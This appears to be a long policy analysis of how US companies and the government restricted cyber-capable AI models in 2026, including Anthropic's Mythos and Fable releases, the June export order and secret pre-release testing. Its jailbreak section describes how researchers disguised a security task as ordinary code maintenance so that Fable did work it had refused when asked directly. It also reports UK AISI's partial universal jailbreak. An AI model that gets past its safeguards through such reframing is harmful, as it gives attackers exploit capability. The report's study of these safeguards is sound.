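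Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on several tests and that the launch of GPT-5.5 had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI found two reasons for the apparent tie. Some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one partners received. Others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum, so the tests could show little difference between them.

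Much of the estimated lead came from four sets of tests. Anthropic created one and supported the development of two others. That doesn't make the scores wrong, but they are less independent of the company than a list of fifteen benchmarks might suggest. The fourth set came from UK AISI, which has no product to sell. The version of the model that partners received completed one of AISI's simulated attacks in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

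Epoch AI could not establish how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws publicly recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million of free use, and OpenAI had a programme of its own, so the increase might simply reflect more spending on searches. Epoch AI found no suitable benchmark for comparing models on a fixed budget.

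Other evidence suggested that older models were already good at finding software flaws. The startup AISLE claimed that even some small, freely downloadable models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than the AI tools he had used before.

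One of Anthropic's internal tests comes close to the missing comparison. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on about 7,000 starting points in open-source software and graded the worst crash it could cause. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest grades, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also reached the most severe grade, complete control of the program, ten times, while Opus 4.6 never did. This fits Epoch AI's conclusion that the bigger advance was in exploiting flaws. But outsiders can't repeat the test, and a single run of the newer model may have used more computing power.

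That pattern supports the reason Anthropic later gave for the restriction. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that the ability to build complete attacks had concerned them most. They wrote this in May, when the public evidence on exploits was already stronger than the evidence on finding flaws. The system card had described both abilities in April, which weakens the suspicion that they picked the reason that was easier to defend.

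### Similar releases by Google and OpenAI

Google restricted two models in the same way. On 21 July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and repairing software flaws, and reserved it for governments and trusted partners. It gave no selection criteria or general release date, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). Google's published evidence showed a fairly modest advantage. Quartz (2026) reported that the model found 55 confirmed flaws in one widely used piece of browser software, compared with 47 for the ordinary version of Flash.

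On 30 September Google withheld a much more general model, Gemini 4 Argon. It gave the model first to vetted cybersecurity experts and, voluntarily, to the US government, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google said it would use testers' feedback to strengthen the safeguards before a wider release, but BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* reported that it had set no date. Google also said testers had used Argon to find a serious flaw in hospital software that other advanced models had missed. To check this claim, an outsider would need to see the flaw and a record of how much effort went into searching for it with the other models.

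Argon's restriction was a slightly less private decision than the one on Mythos Preview. By September the US government had already forced one developer to suspend its models and had set up a voluntary process for vetting new ones. A company might well restrict a model itself if it expects that officials otherwise would.

OpenAI's closest equivalent is probably Astra, which selected organisations received before ordinary subscribers did. The government requested the limits on GPT-5.6, so they aren't an example of a company restricting its own model. OpenAI also had a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. In May companies and governments were clamouring for such models, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). Outside tests suggested that GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos Preview at finding bugs and writing exploits. If so, Anthropic's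 restriction gave defenders less time than it would have without a comparable rival model.

### Marketing or protection

The security expert Bruce Schneier called Anthropic's announcement a marketing stunt, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted a sceptic who objected that Anthropic was praising a powerful model that nobody else could evaluate.

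Suspicion is reasonable when a developer says its model is too capable to release, because the claim also advertises the model. Anthropic could cite a genuine danger as its reason for withholding most of the evidence, and the claim might still impress buyers.

Anthropic can reply that the restriction cost it money. It provided free use, donated $4 million to open-source security groups, and turned away everyone else who would have paid. The free use probably cost less than $100 million to provide, because that figure is based on Anthropic's own prices. The lost sales are harder to estimate, but they were small if Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve many more customers.

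A restriction can also strengthen a company's market position. Google first offered Argon through its Fairwind Program, whose members include a trusted group of Google Cloud customers, according to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that in August the company built the successor to Mythos Preview into Claude Security, its code-scanning product. Security teams that start with one company's restricted model may stay with that company. But Anthropic's first partners included Google, one of its main rivals, and a company that mainly wanted to keep competitors out would be unlikely to start by giving one of them the model.

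I doubt that public material can settle the question of motive, and both motives may have been present. But some facts would make one explanation much more likely than the other. Sales forecasts and estimates of computing capacity from early 2026 would show what Anthropic expected to lose, and an auditor with the kind of access that Brundage and colleagues propose could examine them. A list of the organisations that were refused access would show whether Anthropic chose participants for their importance to public safety or for their commercial value.

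On 2 June Anthropic said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release such a model generally. Within ten days it had released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to the public. Its engineers may have finished the safeguards in that time, but without a standard set in advance, outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards had become good enough or the company had become impatient.

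If the purpose was to give defenders time, it also matters how many flaws they repaired in that time. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, and they had patched 75. Anthropic expected many more patches soon and thought its count probably missed some. By November the maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them, serious or not. Many maintainers are overstretched volunteers, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. These figures suggest that much open-source software was still exposed when models of this class reached the public, but they don't cover the partners' own software, which professional teams may repair much faster.

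Partners are well placed to report on the model because they used it on software they know well, but they have their own interests. They received free use of it and presumably want early access to the next one. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer Mythos Preview through their cloud services, and security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks may gain customers when people worry about attacks. Anthropic chose which partners' results to quote in its reports.

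Some of their testimony is more convincing than these interests would suggest. Cloudflare announced 400 serious bugs in its own systems, which it had no obvious reason to publicize. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, compared Mythos Preview to an elite security researcher but added that the model had found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks also credited OpenAI's models, which it would be unlikely to do if it were only promoting Anthropic.

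Partners could also run the comparison that Epoch AI lacked, by giving Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview the same code and budget. Mozilla came close. It fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox with Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6, but the code differed, and perhaps the effort did too. A fair test needn't be expensive, since Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000. But the partners may have little reason to run one, because they want to fix their software, and an unflattering result could annoy Anthropic, which decides who gets the next model.

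## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic alone decided that its safeguards were strong enough to offer a Mythos-class model to everyone. Three days after the launch, the US government overrode that decision, and Anthropic asked to see the evidence.

### From launch to shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had its cybersecurity safeguards lifted and went only to Project Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works in most cases, and had found none.

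Anthropic had told officials several times that Fable was coming and they had not objected, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). But relations were already poor. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts a Washington Post report that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations to get Mythos, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. If so, Amazon's warning triggered the order but was only part of its cause.

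Amazon's researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw to White House officials during a call about something else, according to two sources familiar with Amazon. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other developers.

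At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios. The companies' names and what they said are not public. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, wrote in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that officials had heard of jailbreaks by researchers at Amazon and several other companies. Anthropic understood that the government had received a report of only one.

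Accounts conflict about what happened on Friday morning. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had no earlier sign that officials considered the model a national security threat.

Reports also disagree about when a 90-minute deadline began. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, without explaining the threat. Herrera and Nolan also place the deadline before the formal order, but The Decoder reports that it came with the order, which Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. The recorded times fit the earlier call better. A deadline running from the order would have expired at 6:51 p.m., but the programmer Willison (2026), who had a script query Fable about once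 a minute, didn't lose access until 9:59 p.m. Anthropic also described the order as taking effect immediately. Most likely, the deadline came with the call and expired at 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before Anthropic had anything in writing. However, the claim that there was a 90-minute deadline seems to come only from Anthropic's side.

In the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign staff, and warned of civil and criminal penalties. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

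| Stage | What officials had | What Anthropic had | What the public had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, 9 June | Advance notice, and some part in testing the safeguards | Its own tests and those of outside testers | The launch post and system card |
| Warnings, 11–12 June | Amazon's findings; reportedly calls from at least five other companies | Notice of the flaw from Amazon | Nothing |
| Order, 12 June | The same, and possibly more | A verbal account, a letter without specifics, and a report it took to be the basis | Anthropic's statement, then press reports |
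| Partial return, 26 June | Two weeks of joint review with Anthropic | Amazon's report and evidence | Descriptions by Anthropic and one outside reviewer |
| Lifting, 30 June | CAISI's tests of the old and new safeguards | Retests on eight other models | Anthropic's summary, and press accounts of Lutnick's letter |

### The legal basis

Journalists and lawyers obtained enough of the unpublished order to establish its legal basis. It was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company that it needs a licence for exports that previously needed none. According to Just Security, Commerce does not publish these letters and has used them fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

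The law firm Mayer Brown identified two grounds for the order in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, reports the same concern, citing a copy of the letter that Reuters obtained.

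Both grounds exist in law, but Commerce applied them in a new way. An earlier rule had covered a model's weights, but not the use of a model over the internet. The department had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it had none. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using a rule about particular countries' spies to bar every foreigner. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". A customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn it.

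The second ground, a finding about military intelligence, also needs evidence about who might use the model and for what. Amazon's report could hardly supply that, because it concerned what Fable would do when someone phrased a request in a certain way. Mayer Brown thought the model's publicly known hacking abilities gave the finding some factual basis, which seems fair, since spies would want such a tool. But those abilities were equally well known on 9 June, when the government let the launch go ahead.

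Officials may have had further grounds for the order. According to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*, Semafor cited unnamed sources who said the government suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. If that suspicion was right, it would connect Amazon's finding to the legal ground far better than anything in public. But it is also the weakest evidence in the case, because the sources were anonymous and it was unclear how officials came to suspect the group.

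### What the jailbreak proved

The jailbreak made a security task look like ordinary software maintenance, and Fable then did work it had refused when asked directly. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has held two government advisory roles, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that she found the researchers had used code with known flaws and needed manual work to turn the model's output into test scripts. She considered this the model's most valuable defensive use, not a bypass.

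The administration based its case on the model's power and Anthropic's attitude. An official told Axios that other models posed no comparable threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set, which implies that a weak safeguard matters more on a more dangerous model. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the flaw or paused access instead of dismissing the flaw as isolated.

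Anthropic replied that the safeguard had let through nothing of value to an attacker. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but all eight models that Anthropic tested could do that too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model released the year before.

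These retests are good evidence that Amazon's examples were harmless, and anyone with Amazon's report could repeat them on the models on sale. They don't show what the same technique would have produced on harder code. To find out, a tester would have to try it on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, addressed this gap most directly. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he said the ability that caused alarm was writing a "proof of concept", a demonstration that a flaw is real, which helps defenders as well as attackers. He said only Mythos 5 and its predecessor could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks. He added that nobody could give Fable all of Linux and ask it to find every security bug, and that Amazon had not claimed anyone could.

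Stamos had spoken with the technical staff involved, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). That is good access, but it is not the same as reading the report, which Moussouris had done. He also organised an open letter against the order, which grew from about 40 signatures to nearly 150 in two days. The signature count is weak evidence about the jailbreak, but the signatories could judge from their own experience whether other models were already doing similar work.

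Anthropic's account also changed. On 12 June it described the disclosed findings as either "entirely benign responses" or minor. By 30 June it acknowledged the exploit code, though it still considered the behaviour borderline and routine defensive work. In a later post on Fable's safeguards, Anthropic listed exploit development among the high-risk uses it expected the classifiers to block. Officials could therefore reasonably argue that a safeguard had failed to block something close to what it was meant to block, and Anthropic could just as reasonably argue that the failure had not helped anyone carry out an attack.

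The two sides were measuring different things. The same post contains a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which Anthropic was developing with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. A jailbreak that takes an attacker no further than existing tools gets the lowest rating, regardless of its scores for breadth and ease of use. Under that rule, Amazon's finding would probably be rated as only informational. The rule is sensible for judging harm already done, but it doesn't account for the possibility that a small bypass is a sign of larger ones. CNAS proposed that government testers reproduce each reported attack, vary it and try it on many models, which would have addressed both the harm and the possibility of larger bypasses.

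### The UK AISI result

The best public evidence for the government's worry came from a different tester, the UK AISI. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that no outside organisation had found a universal jailbreak on long tasks, "although the UK AISI has made progress towards one" in a brief first round of testing. CNAS, drawing on Anthropic's system card, reports that UK AISI had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended the method to longer agentic tasks within days.

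UK AISI's progress toward a universal jailbreak matters more than Amazon's examples because such a jailbreak could expose the abilities that set Fable apart from weaker models. The progress was partial, and both descriptions come from Anthropic, so outsiders can't tell how close the institute came to succeeding. But it got that far within days, and determined attackers would have had months.

Three days later, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* repeated that no tester had found a universal jailbreak but left out UK AISI's progress, naming UK AISI only as one of the groups that had tested the safeguards. The claim was accurate, and Anthropic added that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. But a reader who saw only this statement would have thought the safeguards had done better in testing than they had. The full sentence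 was still on Anthropic's website, but the omission looks worse because Anthropic was complaining that day about evidence it could not see.

UK AISI's work also supports Anthropic's case. In April, according to CNAS, the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, yet GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. Anthropic could fairly ask why the order applied to the better-protected model. The official's answer about Mythos-level ability is coherent, but it makes UK AISI's result far more relevant than Amazon's, and the administration's reported explanations rely on Amazon's result.

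### Amazon's position

Amazon's researchers tested Fable, and its chief executive described the result to the Treasury Secretary. By then, Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. It also sold Anthropic's models to its own customers and belonged to Project Glasswing. As the newsletter Resilient Cyber pointed out, Amazon was Anthropic's main supplier of computing infrastructure and ran a cloud service that offers competing AI models.

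A ban on Fable could steer customers to rival models on Amazon's cloud, but it also cost Amazon sales of Fable and threatened an investment worth far more, just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. So Amazon probably spoke against its own financial interest, which is a reason to believe that its researchers were sincere, but not that they were right about the danger.

Amazon went to Anthropic before it went to officials, as a responsible tester would. But Kahn found it unclear why Amazon had tested Fable's safeguards and exactly when it first contacted Anthropic. It is also unclear whether Jassy wanted an order. He is reported only to have passed on a finding and a worry about every developer's models, which officials turned into an order against Anthropic alone. Amazon has declined to discuss its conversations with governments. If Jassy did ask for action across the industry,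 Amazon's warning is weaker support for singling out Anthropic than the resulting order suggests.

### The terms of return

By the Sunday after the order, Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington. The talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. The first concession came on 26 June, when Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. His letter did not exempt Fable 5. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Mythos 5 thus returned before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. That is odd if the danger lay in the jailbreak, but it makes sense if the government cared most about who could use the model, because it could vet a list of partners.

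Meanwhile Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the flaw and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She was wrong about the fix, at least for this technique, but right about the effect on defenders, since Anthropic admitted that the classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding.

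On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model (quoted in Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable became available again worldwide the next day. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports the conditions in a letter that Reuters saw. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce could restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed.

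Anthropic published a longer list of its own, promising government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, advance copies of its reports on misuse, and computing power for government research. It said the list mixed existing work with new proposals, so readers can't tell which items Lutnick had required. Neither list, as published or reported, defines a significant jailbreak or sets a deadline for reporting one. Commerce kept nearly all its freedom to act again, because a company can do little to stop circumstances from changing, even if it keeps its promises.

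### Users and governments abroad

The order also affected people who had not chosen to use Fable. Other companies had built the model into sales platforms, coding tools and automated systems, some of which could switch to it automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for affected businesses, advised them to trace every such connection and identify which foreign employees could reach the model through it. Customers had to do this without knowing how long the ban would last or whether it would extend to other models.

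Foreign governments had even less information than Anthropic about the grounds for the order. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI. At the G7 summit in France five days after the order, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reportedly urged leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". An ally may accept the inconvenience of a restriction if it hears a convincing reason, but if it hears none, it has to prepare for the next restriction, and the sensible way to do that is to depend less on American models.

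Organisations outside the United States that were using Mythos to find flaws in their own systems lost access too. The 26 June exemption covered US organisations, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for the others. Under its reported terms, the order would also have denied access to UK AISI's British staff, who had come closer than any other known tester to breaking Fable's safeguards.

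### Grounds that Anthropic could not test

The order gave Anthropic nothing specific to rebut, so it could answer the case against it only because Amazon had told it about the flaw. If Amazon had spoken only to the government, Anthropic would have had nothing to send to Moussouris and nothing to retest. In an early version of its statement, which Willison preserved, Anthropic said it had reviewed "the report". The version now on its website refers to "a report that we believe is the basis of the government's directive". The Atlantic, in a passage that Willison quotes, described the document Moussouris read as the White House's report, while other outlets called it Amazon's. Anthropic seems to have guessed correctly which report was the basis for the order, since it later reviewed Amazon's evidence with officials.

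Even a correct guess about the government's reasons may have been incomplete. Anthropic's retests addressed Amazon's report, but they could not address whatever the five other companies had said, or any suspicion officials may have held about a Chinese-linked group. A party that rebuts all the evidence it knows about may persuade the public without addressing the government's actual reasons.

Officials had little chance to test the evidence either. The ultimatum came about a day after Jassy's call, which is what Aghion and Tirole's model predicts when a proposal looks urgent. The government had its own testers at CAISI, but their only reported tests of the jailbreak's significance came after the ultimatum. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tried both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's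 own experts praised the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the order. This would be the best single piece of evidence that the order was a mistake, but so far the public has it only from Anthropic, which the order harmed.

The reversal does not settle who was right. The government would have lifted the controls if it had found a serious flaw and the developer had fixed it, but also if it had overreacted and saw a new classifier and a list of promises as a dignified way out. Fortune (2026) reported that Dean Ball, a policy expert who had briefly worked for the administration, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery", and either motive would have produced the same short letter.

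The administration did little to make outside review easier. An unnamed source told Axios that officials regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", and suggested that Anthropic's choice of her had made matters worse. A reviewer's politics can be a fair reason for caution, but officials could have named a reviewer they trusted. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order might discourage developers from being open with the government. Amazon's part in the order could also make testers hesitate to mention a small flaw to an official, for fear of causing a worldwide shutdown.

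On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order and the names of the people who prepared them. They also asked whether Anthropic had received the factual basis for the order and a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide whether to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A dated record of what the department had tested before 5:21 p.m. on 12 June would answer the most important of these questions. Most of that record could probably be made public now, since Anthropic has blocked the technique.

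## Confidential government testing before release

The Commerce Department seems to have relied mostly on what companies had told it when it restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order meant to let officials test such models themselves before release. If officials do this, they no longer have to rely on an investor's or a competitor's claim that a model is dangerous. But the agencies test confidentially, and the White House has kept most of the rules secret.

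### What the executive order provides

The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), applies the process to "covered frontier models" but never defines the term. It directs agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set a threshold. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects sensitive government systems, decides whether a model is covered.

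As worded, the threshold covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered, unless the agencies went further in the detailed rules they wrote later. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) says those rules apply only to models whose code developers keep private, though Allen's organisation was suing to see the text at the time. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials were considering extending the rules to open models. A small company that is unsure whether its next model is covered has to ask the government, and so reveal what it is building.

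In the order, the testing period of up to 30 days comes before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", who get it before the public. Press reports, including Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, often describe the period as up to 30 days before a model's release. The order doesn't limit the partner stage, which may be the longest. A developer could give the government a month, then spend two more months with partners before selling the model to everyone.

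The number of days was a compromise. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump called off an earlier signing, saying he didn't want the government to slow innovation.

The departments of the Treasury, War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency) lead the work. They must consult Commerce, but the order does not mention CAISI, Commerce's testing body. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which cites unnamed people familiar with the matter, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI kept testing internally and examined Fable's safeguards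 later that month. So CAISI still has a role in testing, but the NSA decides which models are covered.

### What "voluntary" meant for GPT-5.6

The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. On paper, a developer can decline to take part and release its model the same day.

In late June the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and the government approved customers one by one. OpenAI objected to making this arrangement permanent. The White House denied that it approves releases. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the nonprofit's lawsuit over the government's records, alleges "on information and belief" that OpenAI had negotiated a private agreement to supply only partners vetted by the government. The legal phrase means that the plaintiff believes the claim but can't yet prove it.

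The White House's denial may be literally true, because a government can clear each recipient without approving the release itself. But the distinction makes little difference to a would-be customer, who can get the model before general release only by being on a list that officials have cleared.

The government's own records suggest that such lists exist. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that in October the government described 28 messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The partners came from confidential customer lists that the developers had submitted. The messages run from 25 June to 17 September. Their published descriptions don't include the models' names, so some may concern Mythos 5, whose trusted partners Commerce exempted from its order on 26 June,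 but the dates also fit GPT-5.6. The dates also show that officials were clearing partners about five weeks before the written rules were complete, on 31 July.

OpenAI had good reason to agree to the request, because Anthropic had just lost two products overnight. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, taking part might prove close to mandatory in practice, since a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer couldn't sue under it if officials kept a model for 45 days instead of 30. The developer could withdraw, but that option is of little use to a company that fears what officials might do next.

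None of this proves that OpenAI acted under threat. It also submitted its next major model, Astra, for review, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive" in early September. A company that expects to face the same reviewers again would probably say so anyway, but OpenAI may have meant it. Government testers can find real flaws, and an official review gives a developer some protection from blame if something goes wrong later.

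The arrangement is hardest on customers who were left out. A software company that could not get GPT-5.6 in June had nobody obvious to complain to, because OpenAI could refer it to the government and the government could reply that OpenAI decides what to release.

### The suit for the rules

The agencies finished the detailed rules, which the administration calls the framework, just before the order's deadline of 1 August. Three unnamed sources told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and that only participating companies would get the details. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the public and much of the industry still did not know which models the framework covers, what the thresholds are, or which trusted partners get early access. Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the result of a review, or even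 disclose that one took place.

On 3 August an unnamed White House official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified, but said this did not mean officials would "broadcast" it to everyone. Four days later Protect Democracy sent requests to four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles anyone to federal records unless an exemption applies. It asked for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names, and the criteria officials use to grant or refuse access. The group said it was not seeking the classified tests or thresholds.

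The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because it had few resources for the search. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, arguing that the information would be out of date within weeks because developers put each new model through the process long before an ordinary lawsuit could finish.

By 15 September the group had its first records, 132 pages apparently from the White House science office, and shared them with Gary Marcus. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that nearly everything was blacked out. He learned little except that Michael Kratsios, who runs the science office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

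That same day the two sides filed a joint report with the court, in which Protect Democracy cut its request to four items: the framework's text, the documents identifying trusted partners, any record of the legal authority for the programme, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House announced in July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* refers to an agreement between the parties that month. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer had told Marcus she expected an agreement on a schedule for producing records. If the agreement covered only the schedule, the government could comply and still release nothing.

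On 30 October the government did refuse to release anything. It had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. As Bot Mutiny reports, an accompanying index gave reasons for each record:

| Record | Length | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 pages | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberation and legal advice |
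| Draft executive order, dated 24 May, offered as the record of legal authority | 7 pages | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| Messages to developers naming trusted partners | 46 pages | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The case for withholding the partners' names is probably the strongest. A developer's customer list is valuable to its competitors, and a thief who wanted an unreleased model might start with the least careful organisation on the list. Anthropic still named eleven of its first Project Glasswing partners, so at least some companies consider the risk acceptable.

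The case for withholding the framework is harder to follow. The national security exemption covers only information that the government has properly classified, but in August an official had called the framework unclassified. The official may have spoken carelessly, or someone may have classified all or part of it afterwards. The exemption for internal deliberation mainly protects advice given before a decision, and the administration said it had finished the framework. The 2015 law protects information about threats that companies share with the government, and a set of rules for testing models doesn't seem to fit that description.

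The government also did not identify a law that authorises the programme. The only record it offered is a draft containing discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what it may lawfully do. Agencies often have good reason to keep their lawyers' advice private, but they could name the statute they rely on in a sentence. The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, so either nobody wrote any down or the search missed them.

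The Act also requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the secret parts. The government said the 60 pages contained no such part. This is a sweeping claim about a seven-page set of rules whose outline Trump had already published in his order.

The public learned more from the refusal than from the 132 pages. The index gave the framework's title, length and date, and showed that officials had been clearing partners since June. In Pozen's terms, this made the secret shallower, though the framework's contents stayed hidden. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds.

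### Reports of rejected models

The framework's text might not reveal what officials do with unreleased models. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published by Axios on 6 December, VandeHei (2026) reported that the NSA scrutinises such models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He also wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

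VandeHei had spent the week in Washington and San Francisco, but he neither names nor describes a source for these claims, and he doesn't identify the models or give dates or reasons. "Rejected" could mean that the NSA forbade a release, or only that it asked for a repair and the developer waited. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 might be two of the models "pulled back". If officials turned down others before release, the White House's statement that it doesn't approve releases is hard to defend, and so is the description of the framework as voluntary.

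The absence of earlier reports is weak evidence against the story. The same article reports that talks between the government and developers about code-breaking research, including a request to pause it, had stayed secret since the summer. A rejected model would be even easier to hide. Anthropic had to explain the June order because its customers had lost a product they were using, but an unreleased model has no customers. Its developer may also prefer to keep quiet, since news of a rejection could alarm investors or suggest that the company is out of favour.

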